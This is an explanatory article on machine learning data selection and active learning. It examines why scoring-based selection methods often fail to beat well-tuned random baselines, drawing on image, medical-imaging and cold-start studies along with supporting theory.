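# Why Sophisticated Data Selection Methods So Often Lose to Random Baselines

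## What data selection is, and what a random sample provides

Data selection is the practice of choosing which examples a machine learning model learns from. A model that labels images or answers questions learns from thousands or millions of examples, and developers often have more data than they can use. Labelling takes human time, and every pass over the data takes computing time. Researchers have therefore devised many rules for finding the examples most worth labelling and training on. Some of these rules work, but many do no better than picking examples at random, and a few do much worse.

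Data selection methods choose examples from a *pool*, the full set available, within a *budget*, the number of examples that a developer may select or have labelled. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides a method into a utility function, which gives each example a score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the scores to choose a subset. The simplest mechanism takes the highest-scoring examples until the budget is used up. The developer then trains a model on the subset and measures its accuracy on separate test examples.

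*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) defines the goal as finding, among all subsets S of the pool with at most K examples, the one that maximises P(S), the performance of a model after training on S. Trying every subset is infeasible because each needs its own training run, so most methods score examples individually and take the top K. Individual scoring ignores what else the subset contains, so the hundredth near-copy of a photograph can score as high as the first.

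The *random baseline* is the same training procedure run on a uniformly random selection of the same size, K. Each example in a pool of N has a K/N chance of being selected. Only the choice of examples differs, so the gap between the two results measures how much selecting by score helped, provided the gap exceeds the noise between runs.

### Four kinds of choice

Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled, usually in rounds, with the current model guiding the choice. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on recognising animal sounds, the organisers allowed 500 labels for each of four datasets, in batches of 50. A method that picks samples unlike those already labelled clearly beat random selection, scoring 0.460 against 0.390 on a measure of precision averaged over the rounds. Both scores are means of five runs.

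Developers also choose which examples to keep from data that already has labels or answers. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested rules for picking 10,000 examples from very large collections of instructions and responses, and used five random draws as the baseline.

A curriculum changes only the order of the examples. For example, a developer might train a translation model on short sentences first and long ones later. The baseline is the same sentences in shuffled order.

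In preference training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and a judge says which of two is better. Judgements cost money, so developers may use a selection rule to try to pick the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such rule with choosing pairs at random from the same candidate responses, under the same labelling budget.

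### How methods score examples

Uncertainty scoring selects the examples the current model is least sure about, such as a picture it considers almost equally likely to be a cat or a dog. It doesn't require labels for those examples, so it is the standard tool of active learning.

Difficulty scores usually need labels. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) describes several. One counts how often during training a model goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. Another, EL2N, is the squared distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, usually taken early in training.

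Diversity scores measure the subset as a whole. A common version, k-center selection, repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already selected, until every example in the pool is close to a selected one.

Similarity scores measure how closely each example resembles a sample of the target task. They can be based on the number of shared words or on the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

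Gradient influence scores estimate how training on an example would affect the model's performance on a target task. The example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. The score is the inner product of this gradient with the gradient for the target task, so it is high when both push the parameters the same way.

### What random sampling gives for free

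A random selection uses none of this information, but it has statistical properties that a scoring rule can easily destroy. One is that it is unbiased, which means that, on average over repeated random draws, the sample mean of any quantity, such as sentence length or the error of a fixed model, equals its mean over the pool. This matters because training reduces the average error on the selected examples in the hope of reducing it on the population they came from. A rule that favours unusual examples gives them more weight in the average that training reduces.

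The size of the sampling error is also known in advance. For a quantity with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over n examples is σ/√n. If half the pool has some property, the share in a random sample of 100 is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.5. The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the pool is much larger than the sample.

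The same arithmetic applies to small groups. Suppose a pool holds a million examples, and 1% of them are questions about medicine. A random selection of 10,000 contains on average 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 of these questions. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so roughly 95% of draws contain between 80 and 120. The chance of drawing none is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The same odds hold for every group of that size, including groups the developer doesn't know exist.

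A top-scores rule offers no such guarantee. If the model already handles medical questions fairly well, their difficulty scores may all fall just below the cut-off, and the rule selects none of them. Conversely, the group has 10,000 members, which is exactly the budget, so if they all score highest, the rule selects nothing else. Selecting only medical questions would be bad, and selecting 10,000 examples with wrong labels would be worse.

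In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) trained a classifier on 5% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. When they kept the images with the highest EL2N scores, accuracy was 14.98%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. The worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52%. Their rule took equal numbers of images from each class, so missing classes cannot explain the result. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the same rule tended to select images far from the centre of their class.

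Random sampling can miss small groups. A random sample of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the pool, and a sample of 10,000 has about the same chance of missing a group that makes up 0.01%. Random sampling also represents groups roughly in proportion to their size, so a developer who needs a higher share of medical questions than the pool contains will do better with a quota.

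### Headroom

The most a selection method can gain over random sampling is the *headroom*, the gap between the result of training on a random subset and the best result any selection could give. Headroom varies greatly between problems.

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) describes a case where selection has a very large advantage over random sampling. The examples are points on a line, and their label changes at an unknown threshold. Randomly chosen points are spread along the whole line, so the gap around the threshold shrinks slowly, and reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, or roughly a thousand for an error of 0.1%. A selector given the threshold would need only a handful of labels, for the nearest points on either side. Even without the threshold, it could halve the uncertain interval with each label and reach the same error in about ten.

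Redundant pools lie at the other end. If a pool contains many near-copies of each kind of example, a random subset will include some of each kind, and there is little left for a clever rule to add. Moser and colleagues give accuracies for a standard image classifier on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from which the gap to the full dataset follows:

| Share kept at random | Test accuracy | Gap to full dataset |
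|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.7% | 19.9 points |
| 30% | 90.2% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 93.3% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 95.2% | 0.4 points |
| 100% | 95.6% | none |

The full-data result is a rough ceiling on what selection can achieve, since removing mislabelled examples can sometimes beat training on the full dataset. With half the images, a perfect selector could gain about 2.3 points over a random sample, and with 90% of them it could gain less than half a point. With 10%, the possible gain is probably well below 19.9 points, because there may be no set of 5,000 images that trains a model as well as all 50,000.

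Redundant data still leaves some room to beat a random sample, because a selector may be able to find the copies. In *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets* (2019), removing 10% of CIFAR-10 by grouping similar images did not reduce accuracy, while random removal lowered it steadily. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an experiment in which removing the 30% of images that the model never forgot during training made almost no difference, while removing 30% at random lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Selection did better in both cases, but a 1-point gain is small. The possible gain is larger when one kind of example fills most of the pool, because a random subset then consists mostly of that kind.

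Oh and colleagues suggest a different reason why data selection has little room to improve modern language models. These models have already learned most of what they need from pretraining on web-scale text, so later training mainly steers their behaviour, and almost any reasonable sample is enough for that.

Limited room for improvement does not explain every tie with random selection, because direct searches have found selections that do much better. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms*, started from a random labelling order, swapped examples in and out over some 30,000 steps, and used 3,000 or 4,000 extra labelled examples, depending on the task, to judge each change. This is impractical for a real project, but it gives an estimate of what was possible. On three image and language tasks, the resulting orders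 beat random ones by 7.53% on average, while the best existing methods beat them by 1.49%. On pictures of clothing, the searched order averaged 0.761 accuracy and random selection 0.698, while the best existing method did worse than random, at 0.682.

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) used a search that needed less compute. At each step, the search tried a few candidate examples and kept the one that most improved test accuracy. It still beat every active learning method tested by at least 5%.

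The orders that Zhou and colleagues found were also hard to tell apart from random samples. They kept roughly the same mix of inputs and labels as the full data pool, whereas the existing methods took too many short sentences and rare classes. When the researchers made those methods match the pool's mix of inputs, results improved by 2.95% on average. This is good evidence that representativeness, which random sampling provides without extra work, helps make a selection good.

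### How to read a comparison

Studies of active learning usually report a learning curve, which plots test accuracy against the number of labelled examples. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives an example in which a classifier separates messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling reached 81% accuracy and random selection reached 73%. Settles counts a method as better if its curve is higher at most or all points.

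A random baseline needs as much scrutiny as the method it is compared with. Settles illustrates active learning with a toy dataset of two clouds of points, where labeling 30 random points gives 70% accuracy and labeling 30 chosen points gives 90%. The clouds' centers are four standard deviations apart, so the best straight line between them classifies about 98% of points correctly, and 30 random points would normally get close to that. The example explains the idea well, but its random sample looks unlucky.

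The learning curves of two selection methods can cross. Zhou and colleagues prove that in some problems no method is best at every labelling budget, because the best two examples to label may not be among the best three. They therefore average accuracy over the whole curve, as Werner and colleagues do. The average still depends on where the curve stops, so a study that ends early favours methods that raise accuracy quickly at first.

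A method can beat random selection by reaching higher accuracy at the same budget, by reaching the same accuracy with fewer examples, or by taking less total time. The same experiment can favor the method on one of these measures and random selection on another. Liu and Han timed both selection and training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images. They tested Herding, a method that picks images whose average features match those of the whole set. At a budget of 10,000 images, Herding was 3.91 points more accurate than random selection. Random selection needed about 14,000 images to catch up, so Herding also saved about 4,000 examples. But Herding lost on total time, because selection and training together took 2.65 times as long. The time spent on selection was enough to train on another 20,000 random images, for 30,000 in all.

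Where labels are the main expense, the most relevant measure of a selection method is how many examples it saves. Herding's selection took a little over an hour on one graphics card, which is cheap compared with 4,000 human labels. (Herding could not have saved those labels, however, because it took its features from a network trained on all 100,000.) Where the labels already exist and the aim is faster training, selection time should be included in the total. Liu and Han compared methods at sixteen budgets for total time across two datasets, letting each method use its best setting, and the winner was always either training on random subsets or a shorter run on all the data.

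Scoring can take as much computation as the training it is meant to save. Yin and Rush estimate that counting shared words takes almost no computation, but a gradient score takes about as much as training on the example once. Scoring the whole pool with the model to be trained therefore takes about as much computation as a full pass of training on it. Across more than 600 fine-tuned language models, they found that gradient scores gave the best results when they counted only the computation used for training. When they also counted selection, word overlap and embedding similarity did better for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Gradient scores did better only at 70 billion, where a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring.

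## Active learning on images: gains that disappear against a tuned baseline

Researchers have tested active learning mostly on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, and many papers report gains of a few points over random selection. When other teams repeated the comparisons with better-trained models, most of those gains disappeared. More recently, at least one method has beaten random baselines that its authors had strengthened.

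### The select, label and retrain loop

Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, describe the procedure that most of these studies share. On CIFAR-10 it goes like this:

1. The researchers set aside test images, plus a few validation images for choosing the best version of each model.
2. They draw about 5,000 of the remaining images at random, 10% of the total, and label them. These form the starting set.
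3. They train a classifier on the starting set.
4. An acquisition function scores every unlabelled image, usually with the help of the classifier, and the 5,000 highest-scoring images go to annotators.
5. The newly labelled images join the labelled set.
6. The researchers reset the network to random parameters and train it again on everything labelled so far.
7. They repeat steps 4 to 6 until the budget runs out, here at 40% of the images.

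The random baseline replaces the scoring in step 4 with a random draw. The experiments need no annotators because the datasets are already labeled. The researchers hide each image's label until a method selects that image.

Munjal and colleagues compared random selection with seven methods. Four select images by uncertainty. The simplest takes the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability. Two others run one network many times with random parts switched off. One of these takes the images where the averaged prediction is least certain, and the other takes those where the runs disagree most. The fourth trains five networks and selects images by how much the networks disagree. The remaining three methods use distance or novelty. One is k-center selection, another takes the images farthest from the average image, and the third, VAAL, trains a second network to tell labelled images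 from unlabelled ones and takes those that look least like the labelled set.

### Baselines that differ by 13 points

Two teams that train the same network on a random 20% of CIFAR-10 should get nearly the same accuracy. Munjal and colleagues found that the random baselines in two 2019 papers, one by Yoo and Kweon and one by Tran and colleagues, differed by 13 points under identical settings. By comparison, the best existing methods in the study by Zhou and colleagues gained about 1.5% over random selection. A review of wildlife applications, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), cites the 13-point discrepancy as a reason to treat repeated random baselines as the minimum standard of evidence.

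The next table shows how much the accuracy of random selection on CIFAR-10 depends on training. It includes the results reported by Sinha and colleagues, who introduced VAAL, and by Sener and Savarese, who proposed k-center selection for neural networks. The last two columns give the results Munjal and colleagues got with their own training procedures.

| Share labelled | Sinha and colleagues | Sener and Savarese | Tuned training | Tuned training with strong regularization |
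|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.4% | 60% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 68% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 71% | 80.3% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 74% | 82.6% | 89.7% |

Papers usually train their method and their baseline the same way, so a weak baseline can still be a fair one. But a gain over a badly trained model may not carry over to a well-trained one, and a developer who has paid for labels will want to train the model well. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With ordinary tuned training, the baseline there was no better than the published ones at 10% and 20% of the labels, and it was clearly ahead only with strong regularization.

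### Twenty-five models per method

Munjal and colleagues measured the noise by drawing five different starting sets and training five models from each, for a total of 25 models per method. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points, so a single lucky run could easily look like an improvement.

Mean accuracies were nearly tied. At 30% of CIFAR-10, random selection had the highest, 80.36%, and the next best method had 80.25%. At 20% of CIFAR-100, random selection led again, with 35.72% against 35.59% for VAAL. No method differed significantly from random selection in an analysis of variance corrected for multiple comparisons. With this much noise, the test could have missed a true gain of half a point, but probably not one of several points.

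Gains did appear under particular conditions. When the researchers trained an 18-layer network on 30% of CIFAR-10 using Adam, a common optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters), VAAL reached 79.6% accuracy and random selection 77.3%. When they switched to stochastic gradient descent, another standard optimizer, random selection rose to 84.1% and VAAL to 83.8%. The change of optimizer raised accuracy far more than VAAL had and eliminated VAAL's lead.

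### Why regularization removes the differences

Regularization is any change to training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. Munjal and colleagues mainly used two kinds. Random augmentation distorts each image slightly differently each time the network trains on it. Stochastic weight averaging saves several snapshots of the network's parameters during training and averages them.

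Together, these two small changes to training raised the random baseline's accuracy at 20% of CIFAR-10 from 77.3% to 86.2%. Without them, the same network reached only 82.6% on twice as many labels, so the changes improved accuracy more than 10,000 extra labels did. The selection methods improved by similar amounts and ended up about as accurate as random selection. On the 18-layer network with Adam, random selection and the three methods tested finished between 90.1% and 90.5% at the largest budget.

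The paper does not isolate the cause, but there are good reasons to expect this result. A large network can memorise 5,000 images, and it then makes many of its mistakes on images that fall in the gaps between them. A selector that prefers unusual images fills some of those gaps, but augmentation also fills some by producing variants of every image, which leaves less for the selector to do.

Strong regularization also flattens the learning curve. Going from 30% to 40% of the labels added 2.3 points under ordinary training and 1.4 points under strong regularization. Suppose a selector makes 15,000 labels as useful as 16,500 random ones. That is three tenths of the way from 30% to 40%, so the selector would gain about 0.7 points under ordinary training and 0.4 points under strong regularization. It saves the same number of labels in both cases, but the smaller gain is harder to detect.

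Regularization also reduced the variation between runs, which makes lucky wins rarer and should make real gains easier to see. None of the methods showed a consistent gain. The regularized results are averages of only five runs, so they are good evidence that any remaining gains on CIFAR are small, but weaker evidence that there are none.

### Unbalanced selections at ImageNet scale

ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, so saving labels matters much more there. Munjal and colleagues had the resources for only one run each of VAAL and k-center selection. With regularization, VAAL beat random selection by 1.3 points at 15% of the labels and by 0.4 points at 25%.

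In *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale*, Emam, Chu and colleagues (2021) tested more methods and started from networks pretrained on unlabelled images. They did this because such pretraining needs no labels and helps far more than selection does. By their figures, with 25% of ImageNet labelled, VAAL scores 1.5 points higher than random selection, while pretraining adds more than 16 points.

The results depended on how much of the network was trained. When all of it was retrained, two existing methods and the paper's simple new method clearly beat random selection. When only the final layer was trained, as developers often do when several applications share one large network, most methods did worse than random selection, and only one existing method did slightly better.

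Every method used the same strong training procedure, so a weak baseline can't explain these losses. The methods lost because they kept selecting images from a few classes. After one round, the rule that picks the images with the least confident predictions had selected almost 12 times as many from its most common class as from its rarest. When the researchers trained only the final layer, random draws with exactly equal numbers from each class beat ordinary random selection by about 6 points. Such draws aren't possible in practice, because they require knowing the labels in advance.

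Their main method, BASE, aims for the same balance without knowing the labels. For each class, it calculates how far an image's features would have to move to cross that class's boundary, in either direction. With a budget of b labels and C classes, it selects the b/C images closest to each class's boundary. When only the final layer was trained, BASE beat both ordinary random selection and the perfectly balanced draws. When the whole network was trained, it matched the two best existing methods.

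In a test with a stronger pretrained network, BASE and random selection both reached 78.9% at 300,000 labels. At 700,000 labels, BASE led by only half a point, 81.0% to 80.5%, but random selection needed 1.1 million labels to reach 81.0%, 400,000 more than BASE.

### The cost of tuning a selector

Most selection methods have settings, and a poor choice of setting can make a method lose to random selection when it would otherwise have won. In *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023) tested eleven methods on eight scientific problems, such as predicting the resistance of a yacht hull from its shape. They varied only the pool ratio, the number of candidates a method scores divided by the number it selects. In each of 50 rounds, a method selected 40 examples from a fresh pool of 80 to 2,560 candidates.

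The ratio of candidates to selected examples can be too low or too high. At a ratio of 2, the method has to take half the candidates, so its selection isn't very different from a random one. At a high ratio, the 40 examples with the highest uncertainty tend to be near-copies of one another. No method had a single ratio that was best on every problem. Eight of the eleven methods did worse than random selection on some problems at some ratios. The other three never did worse than random, and all three favour examples that lie far apart.

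A practitioner who tries several ratios to find the best one needs separate labels for each. One run of this experiment uses 50 × 40 = 2,000 labels beyond the starting set, so trying all six ratios could take 12,000 labels to find the best way of using 2,000. The practitioner would do better to train on all 12,000. Comparing selection methods on a new task uses up the labels that selection was meant to save, a problem that Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) call the validation paradox in *nnActive*.

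Diversity-based methods were safe in this study, but they may not be safe for images. The study's problems had at most 14 input variables, which makes distance between examples much easier to measure than distance between photographs. On CIFAR-10, Munjal and colleagues found no advantage for k-center selection.

The paradox means that a useful method has to work on new data with settings fixed in advance. *Cleaning the Pool* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2025) combines several methods to avoid having to choose one. Each method repeatedly selects batches from random portions of the pool, and only images that at least one method selected go on to the next round. After five rounds, a final step selects images that together cover what remains. The researchers tuned the combination on CIFAR-10 and then left its settings unchanged. Across six image datasets and three pretrained networks, it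 consistently beat the individual methods, but it needed more computation.

### Stronger random baselines in 3D medical imaging

In medical image segmentation, a model marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan as part of an organ, a tumour or the background. Annotators can save time by labelling small blocks, called patches, instead of whole scans. But most of a scan is background, so many randomly placed patches contain only background. A person choosing patches by hand would avoid these, because finding a kidney on a scan is quicker than drawing its outline.

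For *nnActive*, Lüth and colleagues therefore built "foreground-aware" random baselines. The stronger one places a third of its patches at random anywhere in the image. For each of the rest, it picks a type of structure at random and centres the patch on that structure or its border, so small organs are as likely to be chosen as large ones.

The team then trained more than 7,500 models on four datasets with three budgets each. All five active learning methods beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat the stronger baseline. The best method, predictive entropy, is a standard form of uncertainty sampling, and it won only slightly more often than it lost. Plain random selection was a weak baseline because it ignored something every annotator knows, not because the models were poorly trained, as they were on CIFAR-10.

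The same group then designed a method called ClaSP PE to beat the stronger baseline. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from predictive entropy and corrects its tendency to miss rare structures and select near-copies.

To cover rare structures, ClaSP PE divides 66% of each round's budget equally among the classes. Its score for class c is u_c(x) = p_c(x) · u(x), where u(x) is the model's uncertainty about a region x and p_c(x) is the probability it assigns to class c. A region scores high when both u(x) and p_c(x) are high. The remaining 34% goes to the most uncertain patches, regardless of class.

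To avoid selecting near-identical patches, the method adds random noise to the logarithm of each score before ranking them. The noise is strong in the first round and falls by a factor of 100 by the last, so early selections are close to random and later ones follow the scores more closely as the model becomes more reliable.

The researchers tested ClaSP PE on the same four datasets, with three budgets and two patch sizes, and repeated each of the 24 settings four times. They measured the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted region matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The averages after the final round were:

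| Dataset | Plain random | Foreground-aware random | Predictive entropy | ClaSP PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys and kidney tumours | 41.3 | 43.7 | 51.9 | 57.4 |
| 15 abdominal organs | 38.5 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 60.1 |
| Heart | 78.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Hippocampus | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| All 24 settings | 61.7 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 72.8 |

ClaSP PE beats plain random selection by 11.2 points but the stronger baseline by only 1.7, so about 85% of its apparent gain came from using a weak baseline. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion most clearly for predictive entropy, which beats plain random selection by almost 6 points but loses to the stronger baseline by almost 4.

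The average of 1.7 points also combines a large win with a large loss. On kidneys, ClaSP PE beat the stronger baseline by almost 14 points. Models trained on the baseline's patches saw too little background, so they marked kidney or tumour where there was none. The active methods selected the regions that caused these mistakes. On abdominal organs, ClaSP PE lost by more than 7 points. The smallest budget there was 200 patches for 15 organs, or about 13 per organ, and the models did especially badly on the small adrenal glands. The baseline had an advantage here because the experiment used the true labels to place its patches, while ClaSP PE relied on the model's predictions.

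Longer training narrowed the deficit against random selection on abdominal organs. At the smallest budget with full-sized patches, ClaSP PE trailed by 11.3 points after 200 passes of training and by 3.7 after 500. At the largest budget it was already slightly ahead, and its lead stayed about the same. Better training raises the random baseline, which leaves less room for selection to improve on it, but it also improves the model that guides the selection. The first effect appears to have been larger on CIFAR-10, where better training removed the advantage of selection. On abdominal organs the guiding model was poor, so there was more to gain from improving it.

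The researchers next applied ClaSP PE to four new datasets, with all settings fixed by written guidelines, which answers much of the objection about tuning. It never lost significantly to either random baseline and won more than half of the comparisons. Its final scores exceeded those of the better baseline on each dataset by 13.4 points for liver tumours, 10.4 for breast cancer, 2.9 for teeth and 0.2 for abdominal organs. Plain random selection was the better baseline on the liver and breast data, so both baselines are worth testing.

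Predictive entropy also beat both random baselines on all four new datasets, and it was slightly ahead of ClaSP PE on two of them. ClaSP PE's additions to predictive entropy helped most on the breast data, where they added almost 4 points. Predictive entropy may have done better on these datasets partly because the guidelines set the budget at 50 or 100 patches per class in each round, so no structure had as few examples as the adrenal glands did.

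### A consistent win on ultrasound images

*Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most consistent recent win over random selection. Its method, EvoDiff, uses an image-generating model to produce synthetic scans that are hard for a classifier to diagnose. It then finds the real unlabelled scans that most resemble them and sends those to annotators. The synthetic scans serve only as search queries and never enter the training data.

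The researchers compared EvoDiff with random selection and four established methods on eight datasets at six budgets. EvoDiff had the highest accuracy in 43 of the 48 settings and came second in the other five, never more than 0.88 points behind. They estimate that it needs 24% to 84% less annotation work than random selection to reach the same performance.

These are strong results, but the random baseline was not balanced by organ. The pool mixes scans of six organs, and thyroid scans make up 34% of the training images while appendix scans make up less than 5%. Each scan's organ is known before any diagnosis, so randomly drawing equal numbers from each organ would take no extra work. In the 3D segmentation experiments, a similar correction accounted for most of the apparent gain.

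## Active learning with few labels: the cold start

Most of the image experiments above gave the active learner thousands of labelled examples before its first selection. Many projects begin with a hundred labels or fewer, sometimes none. Model-guided selection often fails in these projects because there are too few labels to train the model that guides it. This failure is known as the *cold start*, and it affects the projects that most need to choose carefully which examples to label.

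In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) tested seven established methods on image datasets, adding one to ten labels per class in each round. All seven did about as well as random selection or worse. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2023) measured how the result changes with the number of labels. On CIFAR-10 with 200 labels, half of them chosen by the method under test, picking the images with the least confident predictions gave 29.7% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for random selection. With 30,000 labels, the same rule gave 88.1%, compared with 87.2% for random selection.

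### Why accurate uncertainty scores would not be enough

A large network can fit ten labelled images in many ways, each with different boundaries between classes. The fit it reaches depends largely on its random starting parameters and on which ten images it was trained on. An image near one of these accidental boundaries gets a high uncertainty score, but a second network trained on the same ten images might classify it with confidence. There are also too few labels to set some aside and check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

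Bad uncertainty scores are only part of the problem. To test whether better scores would help, Hacohen and colleagues trained an "oracle" network on every label in CIFAR-10 and used it to find the images that are truly ambiguous. They then trained new networks that started with ten labels and received ten of these ambiguous images per round. Averaged over 100 networks, the results were poor, even worse than those of ordinary uncertainty sampling. This is probably because unreliable scores make the selection partly random, which improves results when there are so few labels.

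### An easy region and a hard region

Hacohen and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. They split the data into an easy region, which holds a share p of all examples, and a hard region, which holds the rest. A separate learner handles each region. The easy learner's error after m₁ labels is E(m₁), and the hard learner's error after m₂ labels is E(αm₂), so each hard label counts as only α of an easy one. The total error is the weighted sum

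p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(αm₂).

Out of m labels, random sampling gives pm to the easy region and (1 − p)m to the hard one. Suppose a selector moves a small number Δ from hard to easy. The total error then changes at the rate

p · E′(pm) − α(1 − p) · E′(α(1 − p)m)

per label moved, where E′ is the slope of the error curve. Moving labels to the easy region helps if this rate is negative. Both slopes are negative because error falls with more labels, so the condition can be rearranged into a threshold test:

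E′(pm) / E′(α(1 − p)m) > α(1 − p)/p.

If the left side is larger, the selector should oversample the easy region. If it is smaller, the selector should oversample the hard one.

In their worked example, E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The left side of the test is e^(−0.8m)/e^(−0.02m) = e^(−0.78m), and the right side is 0.02/0.8 = 1/40. The two are equal when m = ln(40)/0.78, or about 4.7. The next table gives the rate at which one more label in each region reduces the total error:

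| Labels so far (m) | One more easy label | One more hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.019 |
| 4.7 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

At m = 2, the hard region contributes more to the total error than the easy one, 0.19 against 0.16. But the next label would reduce error eight times as much in the easy region, because the hard region's learner improves so slowly. A rule that labels examples from the region with the most errors would therefore switch to the hard region too early.

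The figure of 4.7 has no meaning for real datasets. If the error were e^(−m/1000), the switch would come at about 4,700 labels. The reversal does carry over, and it also appears in data pruning, where keeping easy examples works better when few examples remain.

The model depends on strong assumptions. It treats the regions as independent, so a label in one doesn't reduce error in the other, whereas clear photographs of cats surely help a real network classify unclear ones. It also assumes that both error curves have the same shape and fall to zero, which rules out wrong labels and examples that no model could learn. If the hard region's error never fell, labels there would be wasted at any budget, and there would be no reversal. Unlearnable examples do cause trouble in visual question answering, where researchers have ruled out the cold start as the explanation.

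The proof that a reversal must occur also requires error to fall faster than any power of m, and many real learning curves fall more slowly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an error of 1/(1 + m) does not meet it and still produces a single reversal.

### TypiClust: typical examples from every cluster

The model recommends easy examples at first, but a barely trained network can't identify those any better than uncertain ones. Hacohen and colleagues therefore use typicality as a substitute, which needs no labels. An image is typical if many others resemble it. Their method, TypiClust, selects a batch of B images as follows:

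1. It trains a network on all the images without labels, so that similar images get similar embeddings.
2. It groups the embeddings into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus B. At least B clusters then contain no labelled image.
3. It takes the B largest clusters without a label.
4. In each of these, it measures every image's average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours and selects the image with the smallest average.

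With ten labels on CIFAR-10, a network trained on TypiClust's selection reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than with random selection. The training was semi-supervised, meaning the network also learned from the unlabelled images. A clear label can then spread to thousands of similar images, so each label matters far more than usual. In ordinary training with 200 labels, Hacohen and Weinshall measured a 2.3-point lead for TypiClust (34.1% to 31.8%).

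Part of the 39.4 points comes from covering more classes. Ten random images from ten equally common classes miss any given class with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so they cover only 6.5 classes on average. A classifier can't predict a class it has no labels for, which limits average accuracy with random labels to about 65%. TypiClust also clearly beat random draws with equal numbers from each class, so coverage doesn't explain the whole difference.

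Both halves of the method were necessary. Picking a random image from each cluster gave lower accuracy, and so did picking the most typical images without clustering, which tends to return near-copies of the same image.

### Margin sampling with more features than labels

*Active Learning on a Budget* shows by experiment that perfect knowledge of the boundary between classes can make active learning worse. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* proves this for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Margin sampling selects the points closest to that boundary for labeling, which is equivalent to uncertainty sampling for this model. The proof uses data in which one feature, the signal, determines the label exactly and the rest are noise.

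With many more features d than labels n, the trained classifier is roughly an average of the labelled points, after flipping the sign of those in the negative class. Each point's signal is its component perpendicular to the true boundary. After the flip, the signals all point the same way, so they average to s, the mean distance of the labelled points from the true boundary. The noise in each point has length about √d and is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other point, so the average noise has length about √(d/n). The ratio of noise to signal, √(d/n)/s, determines how far the learned boundary tilts away from the true one.

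For example, with 1,000 features and 100 labels, √(d/n) is about 3.2. If randomly chosen points lie 2 units from the boundary on average, the ratio is 1.6 and the tilt is about 58 degrees. If margin sampling reduces the average distance to 0.2, the ratio is 16 and the tilt is about 86 degrees, close to the 90 degrees at which the classifier would do no better than chance.

Random sampling provably wins when the budget is far smaller than the number of features, the random starting set is a small share of the labels, and a large pool contains many points near the boundary. This holds even if every label is correct and the true boundary guides the selection. Knowing the true boundary makes the selection worse, because the selector then finds the weakest signals more efficiently.

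The paper also tests margin sampling on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features each, starting from six labels. On most of them, margin sampling usually lost to random selection across a wide range of small budgets and usually won at larger ones. Removing the quarter of the pool closest to the best available boundary made margin sampling win at many more budgets. A developer can't do this, because finding that boundary took all the labels. Avoiding points near the current model's boundary did not help.

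The two theories explain the same reversal differently. In the two-region model, a hard example is a poor use of a label because an easy one would reduce error faster, but labeling it does no damage to the easy region. In the high-dimensional model, every example shapes the same boundary, and an example close to that boundary adds very little signal but almost as much noise as any other. The reversal depends on the relative difficulty of the two regions in the first model and on the ratio of features to labels in the second. The high-dimensional proof compares margin sampling only with random selection, so it doesn't show that choosing easy examples would beat random.

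Other theory favours uncertainty sampling. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang et al., 2024) studies images that contain either a common, strong feature or a rare, weak one. Most pictures of lions, for example, might show a male from the front, while a few show unusual poses or colours. Uncertainty and diversity sampling both pick out the rare kind and provably reach a low error, while random sampling needs many more labels to do so. But the proof assumes that the starting set is already large enough to teach the common feature. This puts the learner past the threshold in the two-region model, so the results don't conflict.

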